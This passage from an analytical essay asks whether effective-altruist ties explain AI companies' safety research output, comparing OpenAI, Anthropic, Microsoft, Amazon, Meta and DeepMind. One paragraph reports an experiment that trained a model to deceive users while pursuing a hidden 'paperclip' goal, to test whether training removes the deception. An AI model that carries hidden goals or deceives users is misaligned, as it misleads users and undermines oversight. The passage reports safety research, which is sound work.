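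This objection also rests on the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, not on how little Microsoft and Amazon publish. Anyone who relies on it has in effect stopped using Microsoft and Amazon as evidence, and has to show directly that the partner labs would have done much less without people from the movement. That may well be true of Anthropic, whose founders were thinking about the movement's questions early. WFTV recounts that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

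It is harder to say what Microsoft and Amazon would have done if OpenAI and Anthropic had not existed. They might have built frontier models themselves, discovered the same problems, and hired people to solve them, or they might equally have sold the models with only a content filter as a safeguard.

### Whether safety researchers follow the models

The inference assumes that EA ties lead to safety research, but the causation may run the other way. People who care about catastrophic risk may choose to work at companies that already have powerful models and good safety teams. A company with few EA ties would then have few because it offered such people no relevant work.

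A company that does a lot of safety research will keep gaining ties to effective altruism, whatever led it to start that research, and this has certainly happened to some extent at Anthropic. Karnofsky joined when it was already a leading lab. Three of the Anthropic employees who registered for the San Francisco conference were recruiters, presumably because the company expected to find people there who wanted to work on safety.

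However, the timing suggests that people with ties to effective altruism held influential positions at both partner labs before there was a modern frontier model to attract them. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017, three years before the company had GPT-3. Mann wrote about being an effective altruist in 2019, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021.

It is also hard to argue that the models alone attract these people, because Meta and xAI have powerful models and almost none of their staff registered for the conference. More plausibly, safety-minded researchers go to Anthropic because it has teams where they can do safety research, and their presence leads it to do more. If so, there is no simple answer to whether the ties or the research came first, and a company like Microsoft could start the process by setting up a serious alignment team and giving it models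 to study, without first hiring effective altruists.

### Whether Microsoft and Amazon could have done the research anyway

Microsoft and Amazon still had some occasion to do frontier safety research despite their partnerships, which weakens the case for leaving them out of the comparison.

Microsoft held copies of OpenAI's models, and much alignment research needs only a copy of a model and permission to train it further. In 2023, according to Vox, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was working on a version of Claude that would deceive its users. It would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to see whether ordinary training with human feedback would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him that the deception might disappear, which would also have been worth knowing. Microsoft's engineers could have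 tried something similar on an OpenAI model, if their licence allowed it, without building a frontier model first.

So Microsoft's low output may reflect its priorities. The best reply is that Microsoft had the means to do the research but not a reason to, since only OpenAI could use the findings to train its next model differently. Leaving the research to OpenAI was a reasonable division of labour, though a company that cared a great deal about the findings would probably have wanted to check them.

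Amazon's freedom to build frontier models doesn't by itself put it back in the comparison, because it never quite had one to study.

Amazon also fits poorly into the group with little safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited it with advancing AI safety research because it had developed and shared tools for adding safeguards, preventing harmful content and running safety evaluations. The same study found no relevant evidence that Amazon had empowered its trust and safety team. Sharing tools is closer to product safety work than to alignment research. But Amazon's large study of weapons risk counts as frontier safety research, and Amazon has few known EA ties. If Amazon belonged in the high-output group, the match would no longer hold at all seven companies, and the 1 in 35 would become 4 in 35.

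These objections justify giving the two companies some weight, and Microsoft more than Amazon. Including Microsoft in the comparison but not Amazon gives a chance of 1 in 20, the usual limit for significance. That figure is no more reliable than the others. Someone who accepts the reliance explanation for Amazon but rejects it for Microsoft therefore gets only a borderline result, and only if DeepMind and xAI are in the right groups.

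### Size and research tradition

The companies also differ in how much research they do and what kind, which could explain the pattern without EA ties or partnerships. The amount of research alone doesn't explain it. Strauss and colleagues credited Meta and OpenAI with the same number of generative AI papers, and Microsoft with far more. If the amount of safety research depended only on how much research a company published, Meta would match OpenAI, and Microsoft would be well ahead of both.

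Google DeepMind may produce a lot of safety research mainly because it produces a lot of research. Strauss and colleagues credit it with 969 generative AI papers, and the Future of Life Institute lists 40 of its safety publications, or about 4 for every 100 generative AI papers. The equivalent figure is about 14 for Meta, 44 for OpenAI and 74 for Anthropic. These ratios are very rough, because the two counts cover different years and use different rules, and the 969 papers include work from the rest of Google. By this measure, Meta gives safety more priority than DeepMind does.

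Research tradition is a better explanation than size. Researchers tend to keep working on what they already know, and new employees join a company because of what it is known for. Microsoft's experience is in security and software tools, and its safety research has mostly been about those. OpenAI began as a research lab whose founders worried about advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders took that concern with them when they left OpenAI. On this account, the companies would differ in much the same way today even if every effective altruist had resigned years ago.

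The effective altruism movement may have had some of its effect through the safety research tradition at OpenAI and Anthropic, which people with EA ties helped to create, but this applies to very few companies. If DeepMind has few EA ties and publishes safety research mostly because of its size, then Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two developers where strong ties and a high priority for safety clearly go together. Because Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, the two are close to a single case.
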